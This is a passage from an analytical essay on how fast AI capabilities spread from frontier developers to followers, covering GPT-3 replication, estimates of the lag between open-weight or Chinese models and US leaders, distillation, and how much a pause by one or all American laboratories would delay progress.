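Expertise is harder to price. In Cottier's model, a typical project spends $1.7 million on salaries and 16 times that on total compute. He warns that this salary figure understates the difficulty because it leaves out the cost of finding and hiring people who can do the work. He also estimates that a larger compute budget could partly make up for inexperience. A developer with a total compute budget of about $10 million needed around four people with two years' collective experience of training models with at least a billion parameters. With only $2 million, a developer could afford very few mistakes, so it needed talent and hardware that only the top three to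 seven laboratories had.

Few organisations met either condition. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known model of this kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one. He knew of no such model from a university, a state laboratory or an independent group working alone. If "many actors" in premise (5) means more than about a dozen companies and their partners, the premise was false of GPT-3 two years after its publication.

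A member of EleutherAI disputed part of this account, saying that the group could have replicated GPT-3 and had partly chosen not to. Sid Black, another founder, had told Cottier that they probably could have done it if CoreWeave had offered more chips. Black later put the chance that they had the necessary talent at 40–50%. Cottier thought this overconfident, because the group never got to attempt the full run and would probably have hit unforeseen problems. Nobody can settle this now, but the reply is a reason to interpret the figure of 23 months carefully, since it measures how long it took until somebody both could and wanted to make an open copy. Many capable developers preferred to build something new, such as a larger model or one in another language, because an exact copy would earn them less attention.

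### Learning that scale was worth the money

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, text and chips, but in Cottier's view they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of scaling it up would be so predictable. They learned this from GPT-3, and both went on to build larger models. Howard had made a similar point about GPT-2, writing that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved.

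Developers can hardly keep this kind of know-how from rivals while selling the product. OpenAI deliberately wrote a dull paper about GPT-3 and published it without the usual blog post. Interest grew rapidly about seven weeks later, when early users posted examples of the model writing working computer code. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor in speeding up similar projects, ahead of donated computing and free software for training.

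He also estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the "scaling laws" behind it, another developer would have needed about six months to build a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws. His 90% range is 1 to 18 months. The laws predict how much a model's error falls as developers scale it up, which gave OpenAI reason to expect that a much larger model would be worth its cost.

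Some evidence suggested a short delay, since DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before it knew about GPT-3, and Google had the resources to do the same. But one of Gopher's senior researchers told Cottier that GPT-3 had given the project an organisational push, and nobody else announced a comparable model for a year, which suggested a longer delay. Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months ahead of the trend in training compute. He weighed these considerations largely by intuition, so his estimate of the delay should not carry much weight on its own. It is still one of the few attempts to estimate how long others would have taken to pioneer a capability, whereas the 7 and 23 months measure how long they took after OpenAI had shown that it was possible.

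### Diffusion cascades

Others can learn how to build a model even if its developer keeps the weights secret. In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, the spread of datasets, smaller models, software and details of methods makes it easier for others to build the withheld model.

Megatron, the code Nvidia wrote in response to GPT-2, later helped others reproduce GPT-3. Nvidia's researchers extended it to much larger models and published advice on dividing the work among thousands of chips. Meta and AI21 used the code, as did EleutherAI for its 20-billion-parameter model. BigScience, an open collaboration, used it to train BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size, on a French public supercomputer and let anyone download the model. Meta also trained OPT partly on text from The Pile. The open copies of GPT-3 thus owed a good deal to organisations that had neither led the field nor succeeded in copying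 the leaders.

Cottier estimated how much time each kind of shared material saves a developer. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, instead of searching for its own. A lack of suitable open-source code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but delayed Meta by only about two weeks, because Meta had more resources and skilled engineers. Missing datasets and data-processing software delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. These are rough guesses with wide ranges, but they suggest that shared materials helped the weakest developers most.

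Public versions of the software and data helped the leaders much less, because Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had their own a year or more earlier. These releases increased the number of developers who could reach GPT-3's level but had little effect on how quickly anyone passed it.

A developer that wants to slow imitation therefore has to do more than withhold the weights. Cottier thinks that delaying the GPT-3 paper by about four months and the Gopher paper by about nine probably slowed other developers significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. He ranks algorithmic insights as potentially the most harmful thing a laboratory might publish and training code as the least.

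### What people can write down, and what they learn by doing

A developer can publish some of its know-how, such as a model's design, its hyperparameters, the recipe for its data and the code that spreads the work across many chips, and a competent reader can use it the same day. This part of premise (4) is well supported, at least when the developer chooses to publish. Cottier estimates that a full list of hyperparameters for a model like GPT-3 saves someone reproducing it about 8% of the total compute cost.

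Other know-how comes mainly from practice. Philosophers and sociologists of science call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully put into words. An engineer may recognise from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail, or guess which of a hundred recent changes caused a fault. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that a developer needs enough compute to train the model several times, because the first attempt will probably not work. The researcher also said that being able to understand and debug the training process mattered more than creativity.

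The attempts to copy GPT-2 show the difference on a small scale. Leahy had OpenAI's paper and most of its code, but he made mistakes in the amount of data and the finer settings. Zellers quickly identified them because he had just trained a similar model. Gokaslan and Cohen produced a good model on their first attempt but made nine more because they couldn't tell from the published description how much better they might do.

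Some of this knowledge is specific to a laboratory's hardware. Laboratories have different chips, connected in different ways, and engineers must design each large training run around those limits. Public code therefore needs work before it runs well on another organisation's machines. Black found Megatron very fast but frustrating and slow to adapt.

Experience at one scale also only partly prepares people for the next. The two years of experience in Cottier's estimate referred to models with at least a billion parameters, which a small team can now train cheaply, so far more people presumably meet that standard today than in 2022. But they may not be able to manage a run on 100,000 chips, where something is almost always broken, and only a few companies can afford to give people that experience.

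### What has changed since 2022

Public documentation has become much better. With Olmo 3, the Allen Institute released its data, code and intermediate versions of the model as well as the finished weights, so a newcomer can compare each stage of a new run with one that worked. Karpathy's nanochat covers every stage in one short code base. Some publications also describe failures, as Hugging Face did with its first attempt at deduplication, so other teams can learn from these mistakes without repeating them.

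Frontier developers have become less open about how they build their models. In every case that Cottier studied, the developer published details of the model's design, training process and hyperparameters, even when it didn't release the weights. He was 70% confident that the top three developers would become more closed, and within a few months OpenAI had launched GPT-4 with almost none of those details. The people who reproduced GPT-2 and GPT-3 could work from a published description, but a developer that wants to match a leading closed model today has to work out much of the method itself or infer it from what other companies publish. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 cases therefore probably make current frontier models look easier to copy than they are. They are a better guide to models whose developers still publish detailed reports, as several Chinese companies do.

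When researchers change companies, they take with them some of the knowledge that papers leave out. Several of GPT-3's developers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the Gopher researcher who spoke to Cottier had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, on exceptionally high pay. Companies would have little reason to pay so much if public reports contained everything they needed. Such moves spread tacit knowledge quickly, but mostly among companies that can afford to hire the people who have it, so they help a few rivals keep up with one another more than they help new ones enter.

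AI coding agents may make practical skill more widely available. They can write training code, adapt it to unfamiliar hardware and look for the cause of a failed run, which is the kind of work that delayed EleutherAI for months. They could also run many small experiments overnight, giving a new team some of the experience it lacks. The leading laboratories use the same agents, often before anyone else can, and have far more compute for testing the results. A small team with a good coding agent could avoid many of Leahy's mistakes, but it would still need funding for chips, and compute would become an even larger part of the problem as engineering got easier.

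## How far behind followers are, and how much they owe to the leader

Meta took 23 months to publish an open copy of GPT-3. By 2026 the best open-weight models were months, not years, behind the leading closed ones, so a few followers keep pace with the frontier, at least on benchmarks. A short lag alone doesn't establish premise (7), that followers can advance without the leader going first. Followers could be close behind either because they are good at building models or because the leader keeps producing things for them to copy.

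### Two ways to measure a lag

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's present score, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking because they can be calculated from past scores alone, whereas a forward-looking figure requires a forecast of the follower's compute, staff and methods.

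The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the frontier recently did. Suppose the frontier has been rising by two points a month and a follower is 12 points behind. The backward-looking gap is six months, because the frontier was at the follower's level six months ago. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier, is also six months if the follower gains two points a month, but a year if it gains one. Predicting what happens when the leader stops requires the forward-looking gap, and therefore a guess at how fast the follower would improve without a leader.

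Forecasts of this sort are rare. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, predicted that by the end of the year Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills had alarmed governments. If the forecast was right, governments had about four months to prepare.

Even the backward-looking gap is imprecise. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April. Measured from o3, V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. But Epoch AI's margin of error for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the top of that range, the model was less than five months behind, and at the bottom it was at least ten.

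The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. A lag grows by one day every day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops, so a lag measured on release day is the shortest that model will have.

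### The estimates

Most published estimates put followers three to eight months behind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, according to NDTV. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

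| Estimate by | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, on the Capabilities Index | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, on the same index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading open-weight models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
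| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on the same index and date | 177 days |
| IFP | Chinese and open-weight models, from past trends | about 8 months |

The trend is unclear. Raschka's figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in mid-2026 and then 64 for Kimi K3's successor. The UK institute also found that the gap had narrowed. But in November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, because American officials had made it harder to rent chips abroad and American laboratories had made their models harder to distil.

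Much of the popular talk about parity rests on score gaps, which are easy to misread. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. The figure comes from ratings on Arena, a site where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In March 2026 the leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model had 1,464. The zero point of these ratings is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating, and the same gap would become 1.6%. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but it doesn't show how many months the gap takes to close.

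Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes two indexes that show very different gaps between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi looks nearly level on the Progress Index, where it scored 337 to Claude's 368, but far behind on the Intelligence Index, where it scored 47 to Claude's 65. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed the Intelligence Index, and that Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model invents facts. Raschka used the Progress Index because it keeps a common scale over time.

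### Why the true lag may be longer

All these estimates date a model from its public release, so they leave out any time the developer had it before then. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models internally for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, but the lead is probably longer than release dates suggest, because the leading laboratories have had more reasons to delay releases as their models have become more dangerous.

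Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks, and a follower has more to gain from this than a leader whose customers already know its products. Moonshot presents Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission only appear to match the original on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Benchmark scores probably do tend to overstate what followers' models can do, but a good score can still reflect real ability.

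Rankings can also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July 2026. By September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Few followers are close

An open-weight model is free to download but expensive to run. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1.1 terabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 14 chips just to load the model. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the user would need two servers. At the Allen Institute's rate, those would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 for a year of continuous use. Users can compress the parameters, or pay a hosting company for each request, so ordinary use is much cheaper. But far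 more people can download Ergo than can run their own copy, let alone train it further.

Even fewer actors can build such a model. The open-weight models near the top in 2026 came from a few Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and the best American one came from Amazon, one of the world's largest buyers of computing. Every figure in the table describes the best follower or a small group of the best, so Moonshot's three-month lag is no evidence of how far behind most organisations with a copy of FineWeb would be. If "many actors" in premise (5) means organisations that keep pace, there are perhaps a dozen, mostly large companies or well-funded start-ups.

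For premise (8), though, one or two followers may be enough, and they may be neither Chinese nor open. If Anthropic held back, the nearest follower would be OpenAI or Google. The estimates above group all the leading American developers together, but Epoch AI's scores allow a rough comparison between them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 twenty-three days later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 on 24 November, about level with GPT-5 from early August, so on this index Anthropic was three and a half months behind OpenAI. The margins of error overlap, and Anthropic's models have led other rankings since. Still, these rivals were at most a few months apart and had comparable resources.

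### What a follower gains from distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger model, called the teacher, and records its answers, preferably with the reasoning steps. The developer discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and trains its own model, called the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token, much as in pretraining.

Followers save computing by learning from a teacher model's good answers instead of searching for their own. Suppose a follower's model can solve a certain programming task once in 1,000 attempts. With reinforcement learning, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce a success to reinforce. A teacher that solves the task half the time supplies a solution after about two. The saving applies to the stage where leaders now use the most computing. American developers devote more than half of their computing to reinforcement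 learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The same article describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that distillation works, but the conditions were favourable. DeepSeek owned the stronger model and had full access to its reasoning. The small model also started far behind, so it had more to learn than a large model that is already close to its teacher.

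Distillation still requires chips. IFP points out that a student model benefits less when it is much smaller than its teacher, so a developer that cannot afford to train a large model also cannot copy one well.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists several ways to use a teacher model besides having it supply answers. The teacher can invent new practice tasks, clean training text, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The FineWeb team's use of Llama 3 70B to rate web pages was a harmless example of cleaning. Grading by a teacher matters most when no simple test can determine whether an attempt succeeded. Checking a sum is easy, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether the student has translated a whole program into another programming language without breaking a feature.

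As ChinaTalk uses the term, drafting includes distillation, outright theft and techniques that spread through conversation. Even if a leader blocked every attempt to distil its models, its followers would still have the other advantages of coming second.

### How many months the leader's help is worth

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. ChinaTalk sets out its steps.

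1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing for AI as their Chinese competitors, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese laboratories. The institute calibrated this step on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model.

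That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, which is close to the lag that Epoch AI and others have measured.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* expresses the same estimate in terms of computing power, saying that distillation is worth as much to Chinese companies as having four times as many chips. The two versions agree because each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time. If 16 times the compute (four doublings) gives 13 months, four times the chips (two doublings) gives 6.5 months.

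The first step seems broadly sound. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

The second step is more fragile. The formula for the lag between two budgets applies here too:

*t* = ln(16) / ln(*k*)

*k* is the factor by which a follower's effective compute grows each year, which is its growth in chips multiplied by its improvement in methods. A lag of 13 months implies that *k* is about 13. That is plausible, but estimates of the yearly improvement in methods alone range from 2 to 50. If *k* were 30, compute alone would put Chinese developers 9.8 months behind, and a recovery of about 3 months would need another explanation. If *k* were 6, compute alone would put them 18.6 months behind, and the recovery to explain would be about 12 months.

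So the 6.5 months could easily be half or twice as large. The close match between the estimate and the measured lag is also weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence used to calibrate the distillation step is thin enough to allow a wide range of values, and if researchers chose one partly because it gave a sensible answer, the match would not test the estimate at all.

IFP's own report of August 2026 uses different figures, with a tenfold US advantage in compute and a US lead of about 8 months. It cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about 7 months to that lead. Ten times the compute is 3.3 doublings, which at 3.25 months each would give a lead of 10.8 months, so distillation would have shortened the lead by less than 3 months. The difference may arise because one estimate compares the compute of top laboratories and the other compares that of countries.

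ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting. It suggests that drafting as a whole is probably worth slightly more than the 6.5 months for distillation, though its final figure barely includes the extra. The two-month allowance for unreleased models corrects the date at which the leader reached a capability. Adding it to both figures would make the lag 8 to 9 months now and 15 to 16 months without drafting, but would not change the estimate of how much the leader helps followers.

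Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the present gap at three to six months, so by his estimate distillation shortens the gap by somewhat less than three to six months. These estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement adds little confidence because they draw on much of the same scarce evidence.

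CNAS explains why nobody has a better estimate of how much distillation helps. A direct test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and two runs at that scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and science and worse on abstract puzzles. Their developers may have copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or they may have put scarce resources into the skills that customers pay for.

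### Claims of mass extraction

Most of the public evidence about the scale of distillation comes from companies with an interest in stopping it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns, although Google did not name the companies behind them. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

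Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in export controls, and that closing off both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company sells the product it accuses others of copying, and it has asked Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal. It also has the best view of its own traffic, but its count of messages is probably more reliable than its account of what they achieved, because the count doesn't show how many were used in training or how much they improved the resulting model.

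CNAS compares the February figure of 16 million exchanges with the data used to train DeepSeek's R1. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. A third of the extracted tokens would be 8 to 21 times that amount, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS concludes. That is still a lot of data, and the September figure is more than ten times the February one.

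Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones and occasionally identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This indirect evidence of distillation is weaker than it sounds, because a model could pick up the habit from an ordinary crawl of the web, which is now full of text written by chatbots. CNAS argues more convincingly that several well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it did not work. This supports the claim that distillation helps them, but doesn't show by how many months.

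One reply is that distillation is a normal technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, OpenAI sells tools for it, and the Allen Institute used it for Olmo 3. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects to treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft. Some American companies take a similar view. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), technology companies signed a letter opposing a ban on open weights and asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. OpenAI, one of the accusers, signed it a few days later.

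This is a fair point about law and ethics, but it has little bearing on premise (7). A follower that distils with the leader's permission depends on the leader just as much as one that does it secretly.

The more relevant reply is that Chinese developers have made advances of their own. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese laboratories lead the world in this kind of efficiency research, even though it argues that they depend too much on imitation. Judging by papers at a leading conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and 80,000 Hours notes that more and more of them stay in China to work.

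The blog Interconnected adds that the Chinese companies that distil do so because they lack data, and that large technology companies with their own products have much less need to distil. It supported this by noting that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of doing so, which undermines that part of the argument.

ChinaTalk doubts that greater efficiency can explain the short lag. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why laboratories with less compute should find better methods faster, since laboratories with more compute can run more experiments. American laboratories can also adopt any efficient design that DeepSeek publishes, so the design doesn't help DeepSeek catch up with them. But by the same reasoning, some of the leader's progress comes from the followers.

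### Whether followers could go first

The estimates in months measure how far behind the followers are, but premise (7) is about how fast they would move on their own. A developer that is always 13 months behind improves as quickly as one that is always six months behind.

The institute's figures still allow a rough estimate. If every leading American developer stopped today, distillation could bring Chinese models near today's frontier in about six and a half months, but not past it, because the American models they learn from would no longer be improving. To go further, Chinese developers would have to rely on their own compute, which is 13 months behind on these figures. New capabilities would therefore arrive after about 13 months instead of six and a half.

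The 13-month estimate may be too long, because distillation gives a follower a better starting point for reinforcement learning and frees some of its chips for other work. It may also be too short, because it depends on methods continuing to improve at the same rate, and American laboratories have produced many of the improvements. And it is unclear whether followers would know which direction to take on their own.

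DeepSeek's history suggests that this last problem is real. A source told AI Under Heaven that without the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 the company would probably be working on self-driving cars, and that it had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, concluded from ChatGPT that language models were a good bet. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but Google and DeepMind had learned a similar lesson from GPT-3. DeepSeek would keep that knowledge even if every American laboratory closed, but it would not get the next demonstration of this kind.

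Some Chinese executives share the worry. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that distillation could keep closing the gap with the frontier but would make it difficult to overtake. The Information gave a different reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that the policy was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Few companies could accept falling behind, but ByteDance has large revenues from other products, and in March it had the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena. If its models recover their position without distillation, that will be better evidence for premise (7) than any estimate so far.

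American laboratories' new protections against distillation also test how much it helps followers. Anthropic reports that its protections have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If distillation shortens the lag of Chinese models by six months, that lag should start to grow as developers release models trained under these limits. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows no sign of this, since it was only 64 days behind at its release in November, but Moonshot may have gathered much of its training data before the protections took effect. Even a clear increase in the lag would be hard to attribute to the protections, because the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips at about the same time.

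## Would progress slow if one developer held back?

If a leading developer stopped training tomorrow and every rival kept to its existing plans, the effect on progress would depend mainly on how far behind the nearest rival was. In reality, rivals would react, and some developers would stop only if others did too, which makes the full effect harder to work out.

### A simple model of delay

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. The leading developer stops for *P* months. Its nearest rival is *g* months behind, improves as fast as the leader did, and doesn't need the leader's help. Without the pause, the leader would have reached a given capability *s* months from now.

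1. The leader loses *P* months, so it reaches the capability after *s + P* months.
2. The rival was always going to reach it after *s + g* months.
3. The capability first exists when the earlier of the two gets there, which is after *s* + min(*P*, *g*) months.

The delay to the frontier is therefore the smaller of the pause's length, *P*, and the rival's lag, *g*. If the rival is two months behind, a one-month pause delays new capabilities by one month, and a three-year pause delays them by two months. After that delay, the frontier advances at its previous rate.

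A developer that stops for *P* months loses *P* months relative to every developer that continues. Each month it stops, up to *g*, delays the frontier by a month, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. If it stops for longer than *g*, it keeps losing ground without delaying the frontier any further.

### One laboratory among close rivals

Epoch AI counted 17 lead changes at the frontier between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Tenure is a fair proxy for *g* because it is roughly how long a rival took to pass the leader's best released model.

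This is only a rough estimate. Benchmark scores have wide margins of error, so some of the 17 changes may be noise, which would make the typical tenure look too short. Release dates can also skew the estimate in either direction, because developers hold models back for different lengths of time.

With *g* at seven weeks, a laboratory would delay the frontier by seven weeks whether it stopped for a year or closed for good. That delay applies only to the capabilities the laboratory would have reached first. If three developers shared the lead equally, each would reach a third of new capabilities first. If one of them dropped out, that third would arrive seven weeks late and the rest on time, for an average delay of a little over two weeks.

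If rivals are this close, premise (8) is nearly right about the direct effect of one laboratory's restraint. It was less true when fewer companies were trying to build comparable models. Cottier roughly estimated that if OpenAI had not published its work, other developers would have needed about six months to match GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws.

### A halt by every American laboratory

If all the leading American laboratories stopped together, the nearest rivals would be Chinese and *g* would be much larger. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The delay from a long halt should fall between those figures, depending on whether what Chinese developers have copied keeps helping them.

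New capabilities would arrive seven months late if they kept all the benefit of drafting, and 13 to 14 months late if drafting helped only while there was something new to copy.

If one developer held back, progress would probably slow but not stop. Other developers could keep using a good training method after its inventor stopped, but training a model on another model's answers helps little with problems that the other model cannot solve.

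| Length of halt | Delay if one laboratory stops | Delay if all US laboratories stop and copied gains last | Delay if all US laboratories stop and copied gains fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 6 months | 7 weeks | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 7 weeks | 7 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 7 weeks | 7 months | 13 to 14 months |

How long the copied gains last matters a great deal for a halt of a year or more, but makes no difference for a six-month halt, because the Chinese developers would not have caught up by then in either case.

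Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described much the same model. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as writing that the lead over authoritarian regimes limits how far democracies can slow down, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Amodei is concerned with who leads, but the threshold is the same *g*. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

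The table is based on the assumption that Chinese developers would be as fast on their own as the Americans were, and recent reports give reason to doubt it. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so. An unnamed source partly blamed the delay on American safeguards against distillation. Another said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

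A developer that took twice as long over each step would need 14 months to make seven months of progress. Each further month's worth of progress would add another month to the delay, which would keep growing until the Americans resumed.

That pessimistic case for the Chinese companies rests on anonymous sources, and not every company would suffer equally. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger.

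An American halt would deprive Chinese companies of the newest models to distill from, but not of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation have a nearer-term effect than limits on computing, because they hinder the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on computing hinder the pretraining of flagship models. If he is right, an American halt would first affect the updates that Chinese companies release between flagships.

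### What the model leaves out

The simplest omission is the leader's contribution to methods that everyone uses. Suppose one developer supplies a tenth of the field's useful ideas and progress becomes a tenth slower without them. Each year's worth of progress would then take 13.3 months, adding 1.3 months to the delay. Within two years the delay would exceed the seven weeks in the table. The effect would be smaller for a secretive developer, because rivals were already getting less from it.

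One developer's restraint could also help its rivals by freeing up staff and chips. Researchers who joined the laboratory to build frontier models might leave for a rival, taking unpublished methods with them. A cloud company could rent the unused chips to someone else.

The chips a developer gives up could by themselves offset much of the delay from its restraint. If one of five developers with equal compute stopped and the other four divided its share equally, each would have 25% more. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, so a 25% increase is worth about one month. That would cancel more than half of a seven-week delay, and a rival that gained 41% more compute would cancel all of it. The transfer would take time, and a developer can prevent it by keeping its chips and using them for safety research or to serve customers.

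AI systems that do AI research would change the effect of one developer's restraint more than either of these. 80,000 Hours (2026) gives the example of OpenAI pausing for a month. Today its competitors would gain about a month on it, but a competitor whose AI did all its research might make several months' progress in that time. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, although an agent's day of work may advance research less than a person's.

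If automation made every developer three times as fast, a laboratory that paused for a month would fall behind by what is now three months' progress. Its nearest rival would close what is now a seven-week gap in little more than two weeks, so the longest delay the laboratory could cause would also shrink.

The result is very different if only the leader has automated its research. After three months at triple speed, it would be six months further ahead of a rival still working at the old speed. If it then stopped, the rival would need more than seven months to catch up. One developer's restraint could therefore matter far more then than at any time in the past few years. Nobody knows whether automation will speed up research this much, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

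### Limits on inputs

A developer or a country can also slow down without stopping. ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might do this and how each would affect Chinese AI. In the first, American companies accept limits on their inputs or methods, such as a cap on compute or on the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

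Giving up a large share of compute delays a developer less than one might expect, mainly because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would fall about three months behind their old schedule. Giving up three-quarters would put them 6.5 months behind, which is almost their whole lead over China. Chinese developers would slow somewhat too, since they would have less new American work to follow.

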